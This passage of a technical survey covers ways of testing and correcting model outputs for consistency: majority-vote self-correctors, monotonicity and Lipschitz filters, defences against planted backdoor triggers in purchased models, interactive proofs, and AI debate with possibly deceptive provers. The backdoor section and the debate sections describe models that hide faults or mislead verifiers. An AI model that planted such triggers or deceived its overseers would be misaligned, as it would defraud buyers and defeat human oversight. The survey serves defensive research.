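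Repeating the procedure with new values of r and taking a majority vote makes errors much rarer. If ε = 0.01, one vote is wrong at most 2% of the time. A majority of three is wrong with probability at most 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. The table gives the largest possible error for any setting and compares it with the number of queries the linearity test needs for a 95% chance of finding a violation when the errors are scattered.

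| Share of wrong answers | One vote (2 queries) | Three votes (6) | Five votes (10) | Seven votes (14) | Queries to find a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 10% | 5.8% | 3.3% | about 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 0.12% | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 190,000 | about 300 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 83 billion | below 1 in 10¹⁶ | below 1 in 10²¹ | about 3 million |

Rarer violations are harder to find but easier to correct. However, the wrapper has to run for every answer, while an evaluator has to search only once. A service that answers a billion questions a day would need six billion queries a day to take three votes per answer, at two queries per vote.

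The vote also requires ε to be below 1/4, since otherwise a single vote might be wrong half the time. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes the usual remedy of testing the program first, discarding it if it fails, and using it with the corrector if it passes. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* proves that if few linearity checks fail, the votes for each setting nearly all agree. The votes from r and r′ agree if f(x + r) + f(r′) equals f(x + r′) + f(r), and each sum equals f(x + r + r′) if its linearity check passes. If 1% of linearity checks fail, two votes therefore disagree at most 2% of the time.

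The votes can agree and still be wrong. If the model treats a dead switch as a working one in every setting, its answers are linear and the wrapper leaves them unchanged.

### Functions with a random self-reduction

The same approach works for any function whose value at x can be computed from its values at other inputs, each uniformly random on its own. Computer scientists call such a method a random self-reduction. If it uses k inputs, a corrected answer is wrong with probability at most kε before voting. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) credits Blum and colleagues with proving that every function with a random self-reduction has a self-corrector.

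Polynomials are the main example. Along any straight line, a polynomial of degree d in many variables becomes a polynomial of degree d in one variable, and d + 1 values determine it. Richard Lipton's self-corrector draws a random line through x, queries d + 1 other points on it and uses the answers to compute the value at x. The inputs are numbers modulo a prime, so each queried point is uniformly random. For degree 10 and ε = 0.01, a vote takes 11 queries and is wrong at most 11% of the time.

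Some functions without an algebraic formula also have self-correctors. *Smooth Boolean functions are easy* (2015) gives one for functions of n yes-or-no inputs where, at any point, at most s of the inputs would change the output if flipped alone. The share of wrong answers must be below 2^(−cs) for some constant c, a limit that shrinks exponentially as s grows.

For four decades, experts had to find random self-reductions by hand. *Learning Randomized Reductions* (Erata, Paradise and colleagues, 2024) automated the search with a program that evaluates a function at related random points and fits equations to the results. The program found reductions for 43 of 80 mathematical functions, and for 64 when language models suggested which points to compare. One was the first known reduction for the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. This reduction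 is simpler if we convert the probabilities to odds, because the odds at x are the odds at x + r divided by the odds at r. However, forecasting has no known formula, unlike all 80 of these functions.

### Filters for the date rule

Ordering rules are harder to enforce because there are usually many ways to repair a violation. If a model gives 40% for a Mars landing by 2035 and 30% for one by 2040, a wrapper could lower the first answer, raise the second or move both to 35%. The wrapper must make the same choice whichever date a user asks about, and its answers for all other dates must fit that choice.

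Saks and Seshadhri define a local filter for this purpose in *Local Property Reconstruction and Monotonicity*. Given an input x, the filter looks up a few values of f and returns g(x), where g obeys the rule. The filter may use a short string of random bits, which stays fixed for all queries, so copies of the filter can give different users consistent answers without communicating. Saks and Seshadhri also require g to be close to f for most choices of the random bits.

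For a single event, a simple wrapper can use binary search, starting at the middle date and searching for the date the user asked about. It adjusts each answer along the way as little as necessary to keep it between its adjusted answers for the nearest earlier and later dates it has visited. As in the binary-search tester, the adjusted answer at the date where two searches separate keeps the answers for the two requested dates in order. With 4,096 dates, each answer takes at most 13 queries, and the wrapper never changes a consistent model's answers.

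However, this wrapper can spread an error. If the model wrongly answers 100% for the middle date, the wrapper returns 100% for every later date. The damage is limited when errors are rare and randomly scattered. If one in a million of the model's answers is wrong, at most about 13 in a million of the wrapper's answers depend on a wrong one.

Saks and Seshadhri's filter limits the damage wherever the errors are. It rejects a date if, roughly, a large share of the answers in some interval around it are out of order with its own. The answers for the remaining dates are in order, so each rejected date could copy the answer from the last accepted date before it. Finding that date may take too many queries, so the filter chooses from a sample of earlier dates, which can create new contradictions. Suppose the filter accepts 20% for 2034 and 25% for 2035 but rejects the answer for 2036. If its sample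 for 2036 doesn't include 2035, it may copy the 20% from 2034, which contradicts the 25% for 2035. The filter therefore also has to find and replace answers like the one for 2035 that could cause such conflicts, even though nothing was wrong with them.

For d quantities with n levels each, the filter takes (log n)^O(d) time per answer. It changes at most 2^O(d²) times as many answers as necessary, however large n is.

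### The cost of filters for many features

For rules about many yes-or-no features, such as the bail rule, filtering is much harder than testing. A tester needs only about √n queries for n features. But Saks and Seshadhri show that, for some constant α above zero, any filter that answers within 2^(αn) steps will sometimes change 2^(αn) times as many answers as necessary. *Lower bounds for local monotonicity reconstruction from transitive-closure spanners* (2012) proves further lower bounds that nearly match the number of queries their filter makes.

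Letting the filter change an inconsistent model by any amount does not avoid the need for many queries when n is large. Awasthi, Jha and colleagues (2014) show in *Limitations of Local Filters of Lipschitz and Monotone Functions* that such a filter sometimes needs at least 2^(0.009n) lookups for a single answer, even if it may also slightly alter a consistent model's answers. The bound is weak for moderate n, since it is only 512 lookups for a thousand features.

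Lange, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Properly learning monotone functions via local correction*, found a more efficient method that fails on a small share of records. Whenever the model denies bail for a milder record and grants it for a harsher one, the method swaps the two decisions. A swap never increases the number of disagreements with any monotone function. If the original model is at distance ε from the nearest monotone function, the corrected model is still within ε of that function after all the swaps, and so within 2ε of the original model.

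To answer a query about one record, the corrector only has to trace the swaps that could affect that record. It starts by swapping decisions between records that are far apart. Each round halves the greatest distance between conflicting records, so the number of rounds grows logarithmically with the initial distance. For a fixed ε, the corrector needs about 2^(√n) queries, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, compared with 2ⁿ for reading every record. It handles records with unusually many or few features separately, and these make up about an ε fraction of the total.

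*Black-box Methods for Restoring Monotonicity* (2020) considers algorithms with numerical inputs, where a larger input should never lead to a worse solution. The obvious wrapper uses (d/ε)^d queries for d inputs, because it tries every smaller input on a grid and returns the best solution. The paper's method searches the grid in stages, and its number of queries grows at most logarithmically with 1/ε.

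### Filters that prevent sudden changes

A function is Lipschitz if changing one input by one step changes the output by at most a fixed amount, usually scaled to 1. For example, a court might require that adding one entry to a record never change a risk score by more than 25 points.

Jha and Raskhodnikova built the first local filter for this rule in *Testing and Reconstruction of Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data Privacy*. It leaves Lipschitz functions unchanged and needs (log₂ n + 1)^d lookups for d inputs with n levels each. When every input is yes or no, this is 2^d lookups, as many as there are records.

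The filter is useful to a server that holds private data and runs programs for outside clients. The server can protect individuals by adding noise to each result, but it has to know how much one person's data could change that result. A client might understate this amount, by mistake or to extract someone's data. The filter makes the program's output obey the stated limit even if the client's figure is wrong, so the server doesn't need to verify the program.

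*Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (Lange, Linder and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of lookups needed when outputs have a limited range. If the output lies between 0 and r, the filter needs about d^O(r) lookups for d yes-or-no inputs, and with high probability it changes at most twice as many answers as necessary. A risk score from 0 to 100 with a limit of 25 points per entry has r = 4, so the number of lookups is a fixed power of d. With a limit of one point, r is 100 and the filter is impractical. The paper also proves a lower bound of (d/r)^(cr) lookups for some constant c above zero, so the filter's dependence on r is close to the best possible.

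### Removing planted faults

Self-correction doesn't depend on why an answer is wrong, so it can also remove faults that someone planted. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply it to hidden triggers, including ones that cryptography makes impossible to detect efficiently. They describe a tax authority that buys a model to identify fraudulent returns. The developer could include a secret list of people whose returns always pass, and the model could still be 90% accurate overall.

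The wrapper should give essentially the same answers whether or not the developer planted anything. This requires the model to be accurate on average, which the buyer can check with a modest number of correctly labelled examples. The correct answers must also be close to a suitably structured function on inputs drawn uniformly from a known set, and the buyer generally has to assume that they are.

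Suppose the correct answer is a score that depends linearly on n numbers. The lamp wrapper could fail here, because x + r may lie outside the range of valid inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two points on a straight line with x, each uniformly random on its own. They use the line through the two scores to estimate the score at x, repeat this several times and take the median. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and their wrapper needs no correctly labelled examples.

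But extending the line magnifies small errors. Half the points in a 50-dimensional ball are more than 98.6% of the way from the centre to the surface. If x is at the centre, the two random points are probably at almost the same distance from it, so a small error in either score tilts the line sharply. To guarantee a score within δ of the right one for every x, the model's scores must be within δ/(20n) of the right ones on most inputs, where n is the number of dimensions. For n = 50 and δ = 5 points, that is 0.005 points.

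A second version uses correctly labelled examples to estimate and remove the bias an attacker could introduce. It assumes that any noise in the correct labels is harmless. The magnification then grows roughly as n^0.9 instead of n, and the attacker can't push a chosen person's score up or down on average.

The guarantee is much weaker for polynomials. With degree 2 and 50 inputs, it allows errors to grow by a factor of about a billion. Some growth is unavoidable, because two polynomials can be almost equal at nearly all points of a high-dimensional ball and still differ by 1 at the centre.

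For yes-or-no inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that every nonzero Fourier coefficient of the correct function is at least τ in size. They use Goldreich and Levin's method to find the suspect model's large coefficients, then build a new model by re-estimating their values from correctly labelled examples. A few planted errors can't change which coefficients are large, so the attacker has almost no influence on the result. For yes-or-no answers, if the suspect model is wrong on a share ε of inputs, with ε at most (τ/12)², the new model is wrong on a share slightly above 4ε. The rule that a lamp is on only when two particular switches are both up has τ = 1/2, so this guarantee requires the suspect model to be wrong on at most one input in 576.

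When the correct answers have no structure, this approach has no advantage over training a new model from correctly labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for random functions, where knowing the answers to some inputs does not help predict the others.

### Wrappers for chess engines and language models

Averaging over symmetries easily enforces some rules. For a chess position without pawns or castling, a wrapper can have Leela score all eight rotations and reflections of the board and return the average. The eight boards are the same whichever one the user starts with, so the average obeys the symmetry rule exactly.

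A wrapper could achieve the same consistency with one query by always turning the board to a standard orientation first, but it would repeat any mistake Leela makes in that orientation. Averaging helps if the mistakes in different orientations are unrelated, but if Leela misses a checkmate in all eight, the average is just as wrong. The lamp wrapper doesn't have this weakness, because each of its queries is equally likely to be any setting. Goldwasser and colleagues make a similar criticism of randomized smoothing, a defence that combines a model's answers to inputs close to x. An attacker can corrupt all the inputs near x without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy.

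Paraphrases are harder to average over than board symmetries because they don't form a fixed set. Two users who word a question differently will get averages over different samples of paraphrases, so their answers will be close but not identical. Rewriting every question in a standard form would solve this only if it turned all paraphrases of a question into the same text.

A wrapper can enforce the negation rule by averaging the model's answer with the one implied by the opposite question. If the model gives an event 40% and its negation 50%, the wrapper returns 45% and 55%. These sum to 100%, so they no longer show that the model was inconsistent. An evaluator should therefore test the model without the wrapper, and the wrapper should report large disagreements. This kind of correction may also fail to improve accuracy, as happened in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*.

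Some forecasting questions allow something closer to self-correction. To estimate the probability that the first Mars landing will happen between 2030 and 2040, a wrapper can choose a date such as 2036 and add the model's answers for 2030–2036 and 2036–2040. If the chosen date lies outside the interval, the wrapper subtracts one answer from the other. As in the proof for the additivity test, using the same date for every question makes all the results additive. If one answer in a million is badly wrong and the errors are scattered, each result has at most about a two in a million chance of including a bad answer, even where the model's direct answer is wrong. But each query shares an endpoint with the original question, so if the model is wrong about every interval that begins in 2030, choosing a different date between 2030 and 2040 won't help.

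For most questions, nobody knows a random self-reduction. It would need queries that are random enough to avoid the model's errors but whose correct answers determine the answer to the original question. The correct answer to a paraphrase or negation does determine it, but the model may make the same error there. Random questions about elections and football results provide almost no information about a Mars landing. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether broader classes of functions that are common in real data have the necessary structure.

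## Having the model help prove that its answers are consistent

A wrapper can correct errors without finding them, but only for rules with a suitable structure. For other rules, an evaluator can get help from a source with more information about the model's answers, possibly the model itself. This help may be deceptive, so the evaluator should rely only on evidence that a few queries can check.

### Interactive proofs of proximity

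Guy Rothblum, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson introduced interactive proofs of proximity in 2013. A verifier can query a function f and also exchange messages with a prover who knows f. For a rule P and a distance ε, the proof must meet two conditions:

- If f obeys P, an honest prover can make the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- If f is ε-far from P, the verifier rejects with probability at least 2/3, whatever the prover does.

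The verifier must also run in sublinear time, as *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) notes, so it cannot read all of f.

Take the seating plan again, now with a million workers and a million desks. The model names a desk for each worker, and no two workers may share one. The verifier repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random desk and ask the prover who sits there.
2. Ask the model for the desk of the worker the prover names.
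3. Reject if it is a different desk.

If the plan obeys the rule, every desk has a worker, so an honest prover always passes. If the plan is ε-far from the rule, at least a fraction ε of the desks are empty, because moving one surplus worker to each empty desk would repair the plan. When the verifier picks an empty desk, no reply from the prover can pass.

Suppose two workers share every occupied desk, so half the desks are empty. Five rounds detect this with 97% probability and take five queries to the model. Without a prover, the evaluator has to find two workers at the same desk by chance, which takes about 2,450 queries for a 95% chance. If one desk in a thousand is empty, detection takes about 3,000 queries with a prover and 55,000 without. If only one desk is empty, the verifier has to check about 950,000 desks, so the prover hardly helps.

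The protocol works only if the model's answers stay fixed. If the model is also the prover, it could name worker 7 and then repeat the desk from the previous question when the verifier asks where worker 7 sits. So the verifier should query the model in a new session that doesn't include the conversation with the prover.

For some rules, one message from the prover is enough. If a model gives whole percentages, a consistent list of answers about one event can rise at most 100 times, however many dates it covers. The prover can therefore describe the whole list by naming the dates of the rises. The verifier then compares this description with the model's answers at about 3/ε random dates. For any rule, the prover could send a complete table that obeys it, and the comparison would still take about 3/ε queries, but the verifier would have to read the whole table. For rules that a parallel computer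 can check quickly, Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson reduced both the number of queries and the length of the conversation to roughly √n for n answers.

In the seating protocol, a prover without inside knowledge would need about half a million queries to find out who sits at a given desk. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) looks for "doubly sublinear" proofs, in which the honest prover, like the verifier, queries only a small share of the answers. It also defines a tolerant version, in which an honest prover can convince the verifier that a slightly inconsistent model is acceptable.

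### Proofs about distributions and learned models

Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur extended these proofs to distributions in 2018. Here the prover knows the probability of each of n outcomes, but the verifier can only draw samples. Suppose someone claims that a model's next-token distribution is close to a known one. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, checking this without a prover takes on the order of 460,000 draws. If a prover sends a full list of the model's probabilities, the verifier can calculate how far the list is from the known distribution, then test whether the model's draws fit the list. This test takes on the order of 22,000 draws.

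Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum showed in 2022 that the verifier can check quantities such as a distribution's entropy or its number of possible outcomes without the full list. About √n samples and two messages with a total length of about √n are enough.

A prover can't reduce the number of samples needed to test uniformity. If the distribution is uniform, the verifier already knows everything the honest prover knows, so it can simulate the prover and run the same test alone with the same number of samples. These proofs are therefore as impractical for whole texts as ordinary tests are. If the verifier can also draw from chosen pairs of outcomes, the number of samples and queries needed for many rules grows only as a power of log n.

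Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, showed that changing the task can reduce the verifier's samples to a constant number. For example, to let a prover show that two distributions differ, the verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of them, draws an answer from it and asks the prover which one it came from. If the distributions are the same, the prover is right half the time. If their total variation distance is d, a prover who knows both can be right with probability (1 + d)/2. For the two programs that Price and colleagues compared, d was 0.586, so about 26 answers would be enough to distinguish a success rate of 79% from 50%, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. The same exchange can't prove that two distributions are equal, because a prover can guess badly on purpose.

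*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, by Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff, studies the related problem of checking a model that someone else has trained. A client can estimate the model's error from a few labelled examples. Checking that no other model in a given class would do much better is harder, and could take as much data as training one. For one class, a single message from the trainer lets the client check this with far fewer random examples than learning requires. For functions with few nonzero Fourier coefficients, the trainer must choose which inputs to query, but the client needs only random examples. For another class, verification takes nearly as many examples as learning, even with the trainer's help.

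*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) covers algorithms that access data only through queries for averages, each answered to within τ. The certificate lists the k answers the algorithm received. The verifier reruns the algorithm with these answers to recover the queries, then checks all the answers on one sample of order log(k/δ)/τ² examples, where δ is the allowed probability of error.

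By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,100 examples are enough to estimate a thousand averages between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The certificate fixes all the questions before the verifier draws the sample, so the algorithm can't adapt them to quirks of the sample. Drawing a new sample for each question would also prevent this, but would take about two million examples.

### Whether stated probabilities fit one distribution

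A set of probabilities is coherent if a single distribution over possible futures gives all of them. Some proposals for safe AI depend on trustworthy probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), for instance, describes a system that estimates the probability of future harms and is trained to approximate the coherent answers that ideal Bayesian reasoning would give. Situational Intelligence's *How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026) asks more generally whether a predictor's answers to many conditional-probability queries are self-consistent, and whether a verifier can check this in polynomial time.

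In an example from *Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012), B has probability 50%, A has probability 50% given B, and A has probability 10% overall. These stated probabilities are incoherent because the first two imply that A and B happen together with probability 25%, which is more than the 10% for A.

To check a longer list of probabilities, we can give each possible future an unknown weight. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, and the weights of the futures in which A happens must add up to P(A). A conditional probability P(A given B) = d becomes the equation P(A and B) − d·P(B) = 0. The probabilities are coherent if some set of weights meets all these conditions. But 50 yes-or-no events have about 10¹⁵ possible futures, each with its own unknown weight.

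No known method can efficiently check in general whether a model's answers are coherent. Suppose a model assigns 100% probability to each of many statements such as "A will happen, or B won't, or C will". These answers are coherent exactly when some possible future makes every statement true. Deciding whether such a future exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, so an efficient method for checking coherence would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

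A prover can make the check easy by supplying a distribution over few possible futures. If any distribution fits m stated probabilities, one with at most m + 1 futures does too. The m probabilities and the requirement that the futures' weights add up to 1 give m + 1 linear equations. If more than m + 1 futures have positive weight, we can shift weight among them without affecting any equation until one weight reaches zero. Repeating this leaves at most m + 1 futures. A conditional probability needs a second equation to keep the probability of its condition from falling to zero. The verifier can then check each stated probability by adding up weights.

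The certificate can be much shorter if it only has to match the model's answers to within a few percentage points. By Hoeffding's inequality, some list of about 4,300 equally weighted futures, drawn at random from a distribution that fits the answers, matches a billion unconditional probabilities to within five points each. If at least 1% of the model's answers differ from the list by more than five points, a verifier who checks 300 random questions has about a 95% chance of finding such a difference. Conditional probabilities are harder to match, because a condition that holds in one future in a thousand will hold in only about four of the 4,300.

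A certificate can also expose contradictions that local checks miss. For example, 900 queries could not expose the model that tossed coins to answer questions about whether an odd number of three events will happen. If a prover must first write down an outcome for each event, nine random questions expose that model with 96% probability, because almost certainly no such list makes more than 70% of its answers right. If the model is coherent, the prover can find a suitable list by solving linear equations. For other kinds of question, finding the certificate may be as hard as satisfiability, unless the model computed its answers from an explicit distribution.

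In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) studies AI agents made of several components that each see only part of a problem. The combined probabilities can be incoherent even when each component's own probabilities are coherent, so Kotawala measures how far the combined probabilities are from the nearest coherent set.

### Violations that are easy to prove but hard to find

Checking consistency is a different problem when a model can answer more questions than anyone could list. In *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, Emerson (2026) studies a model that computes the probability of x given y and of y given x, where x and y are n-bit strings, and asks whether any joint distribution of x and y fits both conditional distributions.

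Suppose a forecasting model gives the governing party a 20% chance of winning if there is a recession and a 50% chance if there isn't. A recession therefore divides the odds of a win by four. Under any single distribution, a win must then also divide the odds of a recession by four. So if the model puts the probability of a recession at 50% given a loss, it must put it at 20% given a win. Any other answer is inconsistent with the first three, and we can prove this without knowing how likely either event is overall.

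Emerson shows that if no probability is zero, the model is coherent exactly when it passes every check of this kind, for any two values of x and any two of y. But deciding whether it passes them all is co-NP-complete, even for someone who can read the entire circuit that computes the answers. The four values involved in a violation are a short proof of incoherence, but there isn't always a short proof of coherence unless NP equals co-NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

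The proof turns a logical formula into a model whose answers contradict each other only where the formula is false. If a formula with 50 variables is false for just one assignment, every violation involves the same value of x, out of about 10¹⁵ possible values. So here too, the problem is hard because violations can be rare.

If some probabilities can be zero, a contradiction may appear only after a very long chain of answers. This makes the problem PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder still. Under standard assumptions, some coherent models of this kind also have a joint distribution that no reasonably small circuit can compute, so a prover might be unable to write it down.

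### Debate with two competing provers

A violation is easy to confirm once found, so an evaluator could use a second prover to look for violations. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) analyses how many human judgements debate takes.

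In the simplest protocol, debater A carries out a long task and writes down every step, predicting what a human would say wherever the task calls for judgement. Debater B then points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the number of judgements needed is constant, however long the task is. An honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocol also requires separate copies of each debater that can't communicate. With a language model, one can create these by removing the earlier messages from its context.

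For the date rule, B would name an event and two dates, and the judge would compare the model's two answers. Finding a single altered answer among a billion takes about half a billion queries without help, but confirming it takes two once B has named the event and dates.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count the bits that the judge must read. If a circuit with s logic gates can settle the question, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. The first log₂ s bits identify the gate that B disputes, and the other three give the values A claimed for that gate and its two inputs. A circuit with 100 billion gates could compare all neighbouring dates in a table of a billion whole-percentage answers, so the judge would read at most 40 bits. They also prove that the judge needs only on the order of log n bits for anything that debate can decide efficiently, where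 n is the input size.

These figures leave out the work that B does. If the violations follow no pattern, B needs as many checks to find one as the evaluator would, unless B has other information about the model. Debate therefore saves little under the date rule, where comparing two numbers takes almost no effort. It saves much more when each check needs an expert, for example to decide whether two legal questions mean the same thing.

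### When human judgements vary

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider judgements that vary from person to person. In one of their examples, A reviews research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because A predicts that three quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, the judge asks raters about that study, and A wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to the prediction.

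The number of judgements is then proportional to K², where K measures how sensitive the result is to small errors. If the probability of a yes changes by at most one percentage point in each judgement, the probability of the final result must change by less than K points. In the worst case, K is proportional to the number of steps. Even for K = 1, the constants in the published protocol give roughly 20 million judgements for a disputed step. By the theorem, this number does not grow with the length of the task if K is fixed, but a practical protocol would need far smaller constants.

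*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) presents a later protocol that also lets B challenge small errors that add up over several steps. An honest A can estimate the probabilities from samples instead of knowing them exactly. The protocol still requires a limit on K.

A more basic problem is that B may know an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. A dishonest A can cause this by splitting an easy question into many hard ones, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), B instead assigns a probability to each part of the argument, and A has to choose one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. This lets B express doubt without identifying the flaw.

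### Returning to a single prover

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. They use a single prover instead, although an earlier result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan rules out single-prover proofs for all tasks that depend on a black box such as human judgement. If a task's outcome depends on every judgement being right, the verifier has to check them all.

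Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore assume that the result is ε-robust, meaning that it stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the judgements change. The prover supplies a list of the judgements, and an interactive proof of proximity shows that a list close to this one leads to the claimed result. The verifier then checks a random selection of the judgements. In their most efficient protocol for robust tasks, it checks on the order of 1/ε of them, but the guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power. The protocols make the prover commit to the list in advance to stop it from changing the list halfway through.

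A majority vote among several people can make some tasks more robust. But the claim that a model never contradicts itself is extremely fragile, because changing one answer can make it false. For a billion answers, ε would have to be below one in a billion, so spot checks would save no work compared with checking every answer. Debate can still settle the claim with few judgements if debater B finds a violation.

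### Open questions and the limits of proofs

*Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists several unsolved problems about these conditions. The proof that a suitable B exists in prover-estimator debate relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time. The institute suspects that exponential time is unavoidable in general and asks for natural assumptions under which a faster algorithm would work. B also needs more computing power than A, and A must estimate probabilities accurately, so the institute asks whether better protocols could relax either requirement.

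Prover-estimator debate relies on several independent pieces of evidence, but an AI could offer many that only look independent and come from the same source. Human judges may also share systematic biases, which adding more judges would not remove. For Bayesian predictors, exact calculation can take exponential time even for problems of moderate size, so the institute suggests seeking weaker guarantees, such as answers that a limited observer can't distinguish from the correct ones. It also asks whether honesty would be easier to guarantee than correctness.

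This approach works only if the model can produce a proof. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024) trains models to prove their answers to a verifier, which is very unlikely to accept a wrong answer to any question. A model may still give the right answer and fail to prove it, so a missing proof is only weak evidence of a mistake. A forecasting model that doesn't work from an explicit distribution may be unable to prove that its answers are coherent, even if they are.

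Like an ordinary test, a successful proof of proximity doesn't rule out rare violations, since the model's answers may still differ from the certificate's on a small share of questions. An evaluator who has the certificate can avoid these violations by using the certificate's answers instead. But a certificate with 4,300 equally weighted futures can't represent any probability between zero and 1 in 4,300, so it would be a poor source of forecasts about rare disasters.
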